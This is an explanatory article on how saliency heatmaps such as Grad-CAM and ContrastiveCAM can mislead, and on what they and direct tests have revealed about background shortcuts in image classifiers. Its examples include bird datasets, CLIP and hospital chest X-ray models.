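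The table shows two pairs of invented networks. Each map has an object cell on the left and a background cell on the right.

| Network | Waterbird map | Landbird map | Logits | Probability of waterbird | Waterbird map minus landbird map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [3, 0] | [1, 0] | 3 and 1 | 88% | [2, 0] |
| A with [0, 5] added | [3, 5] | [1, 5] | 8 and 6 | 88% | [2, 0] |
| B | [2, 3] | [2, 0] | 5 and 2 | 95% | [0, 3] |
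| B with [0, −3] added | [2, 0] | [2, −3] | 2 and −1 | 95% | [0, 3] |

In the altered version of A, the waterbird map is brightest on the background. This is a false alarm, because the background supports both classes equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. In the altered version of B, the waterbird map lies entirely on the bird, which is falsely reassuring because the bird supports both classes equally and the prediction depends only on the background. The ReLU doesn't cause this error, because the waterbird map has no negative values for it to remove.

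Once a network's weights are fixed, it has only one HiResCAM map for a given logit and image. Each row of the table stands for a different network. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so ordinary training does not favor A over its altered version. The theorem does not show how much evidence the classes share in real networks.

Setpal and Liu's remedy is to subtract. For two classes *k* and *k′*, with HiResCAM maps 𝒜ₖ and 𝒜ₖ′, the ContrastiveCAM is

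C(k, k′) = 𝒜ₖ − 𝒜ₖ′

This map shows which regions favoured class *k* over class *k′*. Adding M to both maps does not change their difference, so the last column of the table is the same within each pair.

The rest of the proof connects these maps to the probabilities. Write fₖ for the logit of class *k*. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by *e* to the power fₖ gives

pₖ = 1 / Σₖ′ exp(−(fₖ − fₖ′))

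In a network whose linear layer has no bias, each HiResCAM map sums to its logit. The gap fₖ − fₖ′ is then the sum of the cells in C(k, k′), so the formula for the probability can be written entirely in terms of ContrastiveCAMs. If a cell is zero in the contrast between *k* and every other class, it adds nothing to these sums and has no effect on the prediction.

Setpal and Liu note an exception for two-class networks with a single logit, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. These networks have no second logit to subtract, and their HiResCAM maps already show the contrast between the classes.

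They also write that Grad-CAM lacks the link between map and logit, which is true in general but not for the last layer of a standard ResNet-50. At that layer, subtracting one class's Grad-CAM map from another's before the ReLU, as in the earlier example of the duck on land, gives a ContrastiveCAM.

With 1,000 classes, each class has 999 possible contrasts, so Setpal and Liu also define a summary map, which subtracts the average of all the classes' maps from the map of the chosen class. The summary is easier to read but can hide a cell's effect on individual comparisons. If three classes have values of 1, 2 and 0 in a background cell, their average is 1, and the summary map for the first class shows zero there. Yet the cell counts against the first class when it is compared with the second, and in its favour when it is compared with the third.

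### Background evidence that the heatmap hides

The ReLU causes false reassurance by deleting negative evidence, as it did for the duck on land. Setpal and Liu avoid this by using absolute values to measure how much of a prediction comes from the background. They take the absolute value of each cell in the summary map for the correct class, then divide the total for the background cells by the total for all cells. For the duck on land, the summary map is [0.5, 0; −1, −1], so the background's share is 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculated from the ordinary waterbird heatmap, the share would be zero. Setpal and Liu report an average of 46% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-100. This isn't the amount by which the score would drop without the background, because the measure counts evidence for and against the class alike.

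Keeping the signs doesn't help when the cells over the object also contain evidence from the background. Every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the area of the photograph that can influence a cell, its receptive field, grows with each layer. A cell of the heatmap can therefore depend on more than the patch beneath it, even though people read it as that patch alone.

In the masked VGG-16, the top five rows of cells lie over the first 80 pixel rows of the photograph, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that these cells depend on the first 170. A cell that appears to represent a patch 16 pixels across can therefore depend on another 90 pixels in each direction. The same calculation gives the last layer of ResNet-50 a receptive field more than 400 pixels across, which is wider than the photograph.

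HiResCAM has the same weakness. On the masked network, its enlarged map was blank over the lowest 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture had no path to the output. The remaining 37% could still change the prediction through the cells above, though its effect may have been small, since distant pixels usually influence a cell less than those near its centre.

Suppose a feature map responds more strongly to a bird's outline when there are ripples around it. The map is [4, 0; 0, 0] for a duck on water and [1, 0; 0, 0] for the same duck on land. After rescaling, both heatmaps are [1, 0; 0, 0] and highlight only the duck, but changing the background from water to land has cut this map's contribution to the logit by three quarters. HiResCAM and ContrastiveCAMs would also miss this, because they divide the score among the cells of the last layer and can't trace where each cell's activation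 came from. Detecting the effect requires changing the background and measuring the logit.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers mix information across the picture more freely than convolutional networks do. A typical one, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. It also adds a class token, which does not belong to any patch. In each layer, the attention operation updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the network computes these weights anew for each picture. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

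Grad-CAM needs feature maps, so users have to assemble them from the tokens. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens in a 14 by 14 grid according to the positions of their patches. The values at each position in the tokens' lists of numbers, taken across the grid, then form one feature map, and the usual Grad-CAM steps follow. Swin-V2, another transformer, has no class token to drop. MaxViT combines convolution with attention and already produces feature maps in grid form.

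In a network like ViT-B/16, the classifier does not use the patch tokens that leave the last layer. The logit's gradients with respect to those tokens are therefore zero and the heatmap would be blank, so it has to come from an earlier point in the network.

Rearranging the tokens restores the shape of a feature map, but each position in the map can hold information from elsewhere in the picture. Suppose one feature has the value 0 in the duck's token and 4 in the water's. An attention step that weights the two equally produces an average of 2, which the network adds to each token's old value, giving 2 for the duck and 6 for the water. If Grad-CAM gives the feature a positive weight, a quarter of the heatmap's brightness lies on the duck, although all of it came from the water. ViT-B/16 can mix tokens this way in each of its twelve layers. Swin limits each attention step to a small window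 of the picture, so its mixing spreads more gradually.

Setpal and Liu say this mixing is why their method does not naturally extend to transformers. The averaging problem also returns, because the class token can draw more from some patches than from others, so the gradients differ from cell to cell and Grad-CAM averages the differences away. HiResCAM has no guarantee here either, because attention is not a fixed weighted sum. A transformer's heatmap is therefore weaker evidence than ResNet-50's, both when a background highlight suggests a shortcut and when a highlight confined to the object suggests there is none.

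### What the randomisation tests can rule out

People often defend Grad-CAM by noting that it passed the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues worried that a convincing heatmap may have little to do with the model. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a bird neatly without using any classifier.

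One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change. The other test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real ones.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights became random and broke into more disconnected pieces after training on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, so a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and fail another.

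Grad-CAM passed the test, but this result depends partly on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare the maps before and after randomisation. On one of them, the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, Grad-CAM's maps on an ImageNet network stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them look alike on this measure.

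Even a clear pass would show only that the heatmap depends on the weights, not that it does so correctly. A method that flipped perfect heatmaps left to right would pass both tests and highlight the wrong side of every picture. The two-cell Grad-CAM map of [2, 2] would also change if the weights changed, yet it is wrong about the background. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule methods out and write that they are not giving "a verdict on existing methods".

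Passing the weight test doesn't show that a heatmap highlights what the model sees, for the same reason that the test can't detect the flipped maps. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that randomising a new transformer's weights changes its heatmaps a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the failures too. Many ImageNet photographs have a single object in the centre. An untrained network may respond to that object simply because nothing else stands out, so its heatmap can resemble the trained network's even if the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the trained network should use only part of what is visible. In one, each picture contained two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso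 and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

They did not include Grad-CAM in these experiments. Their design is still more informative than randomisation alone, because the experimenter knows in advance roughly where a correct heatmap should fall. The expected location is only approximate because the network trained on paired photographs reached an accuracy of about 77% and nothing forced it to ignore the baboon completely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did force a network to ignore part of the picture, by setting weights to zero, and Grad-CAM still highlighted that part.

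## Which background cues have heatmaps exposed in photographs?

Grad-CAM can highlight a background that a model ignores, so a bright background on a heatmap needs a second test, such as removing the object or changing the scene. Researchers have run such tests in some of the best-known cases but not all.

### Doctors, nurses and a misattributed husky

The first well-known case involves a cue on the person rather than in the background. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each class. It did well on other pictures from the same search but scored only 82% at test time. Its Grad-CAM maps fell on faces and hairstyles, and it mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results were skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse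 pictures. The team added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network, which then scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

Labeling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be correct for about 86% of the original training pictures, but for only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was close to that balance, a network that scored 82% must have used cues besides gender, perhaps clothing.

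The errors support the heatmaps because they show the same bias without relying on gradients. The heatmaps alone could not have shown that the cue was gender, since a network that responded to nurses' caps would also highlight the head. The improvement after rebalancing also fits the gender explanation, though the new pictures may also have brought new poses, clothes and rooms. Editing only the face and hair would have been a more direct test.

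People often credit Grad-CAM with the example of a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. The example comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a different method, LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. Unlike Grad-CAM, it needs neither gradients nor feature maps. The researchers planted the snow shortcut on purpose, by training the classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, rather than finding it by chance in an ordinary classifier.

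### How much of the score comes from the background

Setpal and Liu measured how much ordinarily trained ResNet-50s used the background on four datasets. They used their ContrastiveCAMs instead of Grad-CAM and calculated the share of each map's total absolute value that lay outside the object.

| Test set | Share from the background | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
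| Waterbirds-100 | 46% | 98.7% | 41.7% |
| Spawrious (many-to-many, hard) | 45% | – | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-BG | 32% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Hard ImageNet | 69% | 95.8% | – |

On Waterbirds-100, accuracy under shift was 41.7%. A network that was merely unsure about the birds should score about 50% by guessing, so this one probably often relied more on the scenery than on the bird. This evidence doesn't depend on any heatmap. Another convolutional network, EfficientNetV2, showed a similar drop, from 91.1% to 39.3%.

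The background share is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Waterbirds-100 and Spawrious have almost the same share, but accuracy under shift is 41.7% on one and 81.5% on the other. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of classes. Still, the share counts background evidence for and against the correct class alike, and only evidence against it causes errors.

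The share also depends on the size of the last layer's grid. When Setpal and Liu increased it from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14, the share on Waterbirds-100 rose from 46% to 59%. Accuracy under shift went from 41.7% to 38.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

On ImageNet-BG, which puts ImageNet objects on new backgrounds, the ResNet-50 lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy, and the smaller ResNet-18 lost 15, falling from 73.5% to 58.4%. Some of this loss may come from damaged cut-outs or unnatural-looking composites, so these figures are best treated as upper limits on the harm from losing the familiar background.

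Hard ImageNet has the highest background share, with an average of 69% of the attribution. Its objects cover only about 14% of the picture, however, so a completely uniform map would put about 86% on the background. Per unit of area, the object therefore received nearly three times as much attribution as its surroundings. In one Hard ImageNet photograph, of a baseball player, 61.4% of the attribution fell on the playing field. In an ImageNet-BG photograph of a bee, 55.4% fell on the flower.

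The removal tests on Hard ImageNet are more informative. The network chose the correct class in 95.8% of the pictures when the object was visible and 82.4% when it was greyed out. A grey silhouette can reveal the object's shape, but when a grey box hid the outline too, accuracy was still 79.4%, so the surroundings were enough to produce the right label in roughly four pictures in five. Guessing among the 15 classes would give about 7%. In another test, random noise on the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object, although the background also covers much more of the picture.

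### Bird feeders, graffiti and water jets

Hard ImageNet covers only 15 classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, describes a search of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with Grad-CAM as one of three pieces of evidence.

The search starts from the 2,048 numbers, one for each feature map, that a ResNet-50 adds up to produce a logit. For each class, the team collected these numbers over all the training pictures and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of measurements varies. The logit of class *k* for a picture *x* can then be rewritten as

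fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component *l*. A component can correspond to a particular subset of the training pictures. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

For ten components of each class, a person looked at:

- a picture that a program had made from plain grey by adjusting the pixels to increase the component
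- the five training pictures with the highest values of the component
- Grad-CAM maps of all these pictures, with the component in place of the class logit.

The person marked a component as spurious if the artificial picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. Marking components for all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

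An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. It counted a feature as spurious mainly when at least three of five people judged the highlighted region to be off the object. The two searches used different networks and candidates, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that the earlier work didn't show whether those features alone could make a network predict the class.

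They tested this with real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of each component, looked through the top results, and added pictures from Flickr where necessary. Four classifiers labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. These photographs are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, and they have none of the artificial grey patches used in the Hard ImageNet tests.

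The standard ImageNet test set can miss such faults because it has no class for an empty feeder. Other cues, such as water jets, do cause errors on this test set. The jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains but are more common in the fireboat pictures, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

The team then built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 cues. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a genuine picture of the class a higher probability for that class than a cue-only picture. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two. The ResNet-50 used in the search averaged 0.63. ConvNeXt-L, a larger convolutional network, scored 0.80 when trained only on the standard ImageNet and 0.91 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes. Bird feeders, flags and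 eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, which may explain part of the improvement. However, flags and shop fronts still strongly affected the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop".

The team accepted a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers had already mislabeled it, so these scores do not give an error rate for ordinary pictures of feeders or graffiti. The dataset does show that the cue can be enough to mislead a classifier in a real photograph.

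### Planting a cue and switching it on and off

Experimenters can create a background cue instead of searching for one. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a training set in which every bird appears against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The researchers compared maps from several attribution methods, which score the parts of an input as Grad-CAM does, with a reference map that included the background. The maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match, while random noise scored almost zero.

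These scores suggest that the methods detected the planted background, but the reference map was not fully independent of the methods being scored. The researchers weighted each method's reference map by that method's own attribution for the background without the animal. A high score therefore partly reflects how similar a method's attribution for the background is with and without the animal.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues controlled the background cue more closely in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, generating six datasets of traffic signs that differ only in how strongly the background correlates with the type of sign and how much the camera varies. They measured the background's importance with Grad-CAM and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs by estimating what each adds in combination with the others.

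The pictures are computer renderings, so their realism matters. They come from the software behind *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), a set of 105,500 pictures covering 211 German traffic signs. A generative network adds dirt and wear to the signs, and a physical simulation supplies the lighting. Sielemann and colleagues evaluated the pictures' realism against a benchmark of real German signs.

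In ordinary photographs, a highlighted background might reflect a shortcut, a blurred sign or an error in the heatmap, and it is hard to change one of these without the others. In the synthetic datasets, the background correlation can change while the signs and cameras stay the same. The study measures when and by how much the background becomes more important as the training data change. This tests the common assumption that a highlight on the object means genuine learning and a highlight on the background means overfitting. The datasets also allow a check without heatmaps, because a network that relies on the background should lose accuracy when the correlation is removed.

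### Camera traps in new places

Biologists leave camera traps in one place to photograph passing animals. Pictures from the same camera share almost the same scenery, so if a camera mostly records coyotes, the rocks and bushes in front of it also predict "coyote". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps to test whether a classifier trained on pictures from a few locations would work at others. Both finding and naming the animals were harder at new locations, especially naming.

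This is what a background shortcut would produce, but the researchers note that the lighting also differs between places. Over longer distances, the species differ too. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, which they attribute to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. A classifier cannot name a species it never learned, even if it ignores the background. To address both problems, they first run a general animal detector, then train a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region.

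The pictures themselves can also be difficult. *WildIng* (2026) pairs camera-trap pictures from the African savanna with those from the 2018 study, which were taken in the southwestern United States. The American pictures include dark night scenes, motion blur, animals partly hidden by plants and animals very close to the camera. If a heatmap fell on the bushes in such a picture, the network might have learned a shortcut, or it might have had little visible detail of the animal to use.

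Camera-trap images are good evidence that classifiers generalise badly to new places, but weaker evidence that the background is the reason, because species and image quality also change between cameras. Pasting the same animal into scenes from different cameras would separate the effect of the background from those other changes.

The 2018 study is also often cited for the example of a classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach. *Spurious Features Everywhere* attributes this failure to the missing grass. A heatmap is poorly suited to finding this kind of error because the picture contains no grass to highlight.

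### CLIP and the CounterAnimals benchmark

CLIP is a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a list of class names, without further training on those classes. CounterAnimals is a collection of animal photographs that tests whether CLIP depends on backgrounds. CLIP is less accurate on the collection's hard set, which is supposed to show animals against unusual backgrounds, than on its easy set. The difference in accuracy is taken as a measure of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

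Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested this interpretation in *Concept Regions Matter* with their own method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). Their main tests used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 transformer. CCI groups patches with similar tokens, which tends to separate the water from the bird. It then blocks the network's access to each group in turn and records how far the match between the picture and the text drops. The block applies in every layer, so information from the water cannot reach the classifier through the bird's tokens, as it can with Grad-CAM.

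To compare methods, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most highlighted pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy should fall quickly if the heatmap is good, so a lower average accuracy is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.34, only slightly better than CLIP's raw attention weights at 0.38, while CCI scored 0.18. The comparison may favour CCI somewhat, since both CCI and the test remove parts of the picture. Even so, Grad-CAM's score gives little reason to trust its maps on CLIP.

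The researchers next drew a CCI map for the class CLIP predicted and compared it with masks of the animal and the background. They counted an error as background-driven if the map mainly overlapped the background.

| CounterAnimals set | Misclassified pictures | Share of errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.1% | 6.23% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 7.26% |

Multiplying the columns gives background-driven errors in about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones. This difference of 1.4 percentage points is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as when it called a jaguar a cheetah while the heatmap highlighted the animal. The hard pictures also differed in pose and other ways. Correct answers could depend on the background too, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from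 the water around it.

The results show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of background reliance, but they probably underestimate the effect of the background. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 3 to the score for "jaguar" and 4 to the score for "cheetah", and a forest adds 2 to "jaguar". In a forest, "jaguar" wins by 5 to 4. Against a plain wall, "cheetah" wins by 4 to 3, and the map for "cheetah" lies entirely on the animal. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although changing the background caused the error, as with the missing grass behind the cow.

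The researchers' own dataset, COVAR, suggests that such errors may matter. To build it, the researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop exceeded 50 points for three classes and was close to zero for three others. But only 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures counted as background-driven, and these errors affected about 7% of the pictures. Even if CLIP had made none of them on the original photographs, they would explain less than a third of the lost accuracy. Missing background cues could explain some of the rest, but the editing model may also have altered the objects.

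COVAR also varies object size, and the background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9% when the objects were smaller. This fits the heavy reliance on surroundings in Hard ImageNet, where the objects are also small. Among the 18 versions of CLIP and related models in the study, larger models were usually more accurate, but model size alone did not remove the problem. Smaller patches seemed to help. Of two models with the same training data, the one with 32-pixel patches had a background-driven share of 50.7% on small objects, compared with 30.5% for the one with 16-pixel patches.

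### When the background is legitimate evidence

Some highlighted backgrounds are useful evidence that people would also use. Eucalyptus leaves make it more likely that a grey shape in a tree is a koala, so a classifier can reasonably use them. The fault in the koala case is that the classifier predicted a koala from the leaves even with no animal present.

ImageNet tests usually crop the picture, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that the crop often leaves no visible object for classes such as "balance beam" and "puck". A classifier can still get these pictures right by recognising a gymnasium or an ice rink, so one that ignored the background would lose accuracy on the test without being any worse at recognising beams and pucks.

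Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on where the classifier will be used. If camera traps stay in place, the scenery can help the classifier identify the animals that usually visit each one, but relying on scenery becomes a fault when biologists move the cameras.

Selvaraju and colleagues objected to the doctor and nurse classifier partly because it had learned a gender stereotype. That objection would apply even in a hospital where nearly all the doctors were men and the stereotype caused few errors.

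## What have heatmaps shown about medical classifiers used on data from other hospitals?

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital that took it. Technicians place a small metal letter near the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of this laterality marker varies between hospitals. The picture's borders, the software that processes it and the projection, which is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, also vary. The X-rays enter through the back in a posterior-anterior (PA) view and through the front in an anterior-posterior (AP) view. The AP view suits patients who are too ill to stand, so the projection also hints at how ill the patient is. Photographs of skin can include a ruler, a coloured patch for calibrating the camera, or dark corners outside the instrument's round field of view.

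None of these marks is a sign of disease. They become spurious cues when a classifier is trained on pooled images from hospitals that differ in both their marks and their rates of disease. Recognising the hospital then lowers the training loss, but it doesn't help with images from hospitals outside the training data.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at an Indiana network. The team trained convolutional networks on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and kept the Indiana data for external testing.

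They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen picture with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Training data | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
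| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources has an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but within each hospital it does about as well as the network trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain comes from telling the hospitals apart. Scoring each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, already gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

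A rough calculation from the overall disease rates shows why. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the pictures without pneumonia come from NIH. Given one random picture with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time and ties them 25% of the time. Counting half of the ties as correct gives about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. That comparison makes the network's failure to transfer look worse than it was, because the 0.931 is inflated. The network's AUC in Indiana was higher than its AUC within either of the hospitals it was trained on. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

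A second experiment gives better evidence that the networks used which hospital a patient came from. The team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
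| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. As the difference between the rates grew, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The rise is well outside the margin of error, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for the most uneven set and the balanced one overlap.

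The study's heatmaps came from a different network, which the team had trained to identify the hospital rather than detect pneumonia. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The team used class activation mapping on a 7-by-7 grid and applied the softmax to the three hospital scores within each cell. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells individually gave NIH a probability of at least 95%.

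The corners contributed most, and in individual pictures the brightest spot was often the metal marker. But the marker stood out only after the researchers subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and then the map's average. The bright spot therefore shows that the marker contributed more than other areas, and removing it would probably have left plenty of clues to the hospital. Some of the spread of these clues across the map may come from the cells' large receptive fields.

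If most of the picture identifies the hospital, a heatmap that highlights the lungs could come from a pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital's image processing there. The maps also can't show whether the pneumonia networks used the metal markers in particular. The experiment with uneven rates shows that the networks used the source, but not whether they identified it from the marker or from other clues.

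The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

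A cue can work at every hospital without helping doctors diagnose patients. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube may do well on data from many hospitals, but it would miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet and still need the diagnosis.

The projection is another likely shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained so that its predictions don't depend on whether the view is AP or PA. It did better on data from an outside hospital than a classifier trained the ordinary way. This suggests that the ordinary classifier did worse partly because it relied on the projection, though the changed training may have helped in other ways too.

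### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Anything that separates the two collections then predicts the label perfectly, as the water does in Waterbirds-100. The researcher Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school.

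DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier to see what it learned. Their first dataset drew on 408 positive X-rays from a public repository, which had gathered them from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The second drew on 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers discarded some unsuitable views from all four collections before training.

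The network trained on the first dataset did very well on new pictures from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Performance was measured by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the margin above 0.5. The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because its pictures came from one region, but a network trained on it also did well on pictures from that dataset and poorly on the other one.

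Such a drop could have causes other than shortcuts. A simpler network might have generalised better, but the gap remained when the team tried two. The Spanish positives also included patients whose X-rays might show no sign of the disease, because their labels came from a laboratory test. The gap remained even when the team counted only pictures in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

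To find out which cues the network used, DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with Expected Gradients, not Grad-CAM. The method starts from a reference picture, changes it gradually into the picture it is explaining, and tracks how each pixel's change affects the output. For pixel *i* of a picture *x*, the score is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where *f* is the network's output and *x′* is a reference picture, here a COVID-negative picture from the training set. The software computes the gradient at a blend of the two pictures, x′ + α(x − x′), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averages over many references and blends. The result has one value per pixel, so there is no coarse grid. A pixel with no path to the output always has a gradient of zero and receives no score, which avoids the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in Grad-CAM.

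The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the repository of published figures. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm (the muscle below the lungs) and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-positive image, they highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places, whose appearance more likely reflects differences in projection and patient positioning.

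DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and, for comparison, 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random patches had a larger effect. For the positive X-ray, the new marker lowered the log-odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tend to be in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700.

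These edits confirm what the heatmaps suggested about the markers and the shoulders. The detailed results come from very few pictures, so they show that these cues can have a large effect on a prediction but not how often the cues determine it.

The team also trained a pair of generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifier usually assigned the altered images to the other class. Because the networks made these changes together, this test can't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

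DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifier's performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on new data, and that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's sex or the projection. Networks trained to recognise sex or projection did work on both datasets, which shows that these cues were available but not that the classifier used them, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, a classifier can pass a test at another hospital while using a shortcut that also works there.

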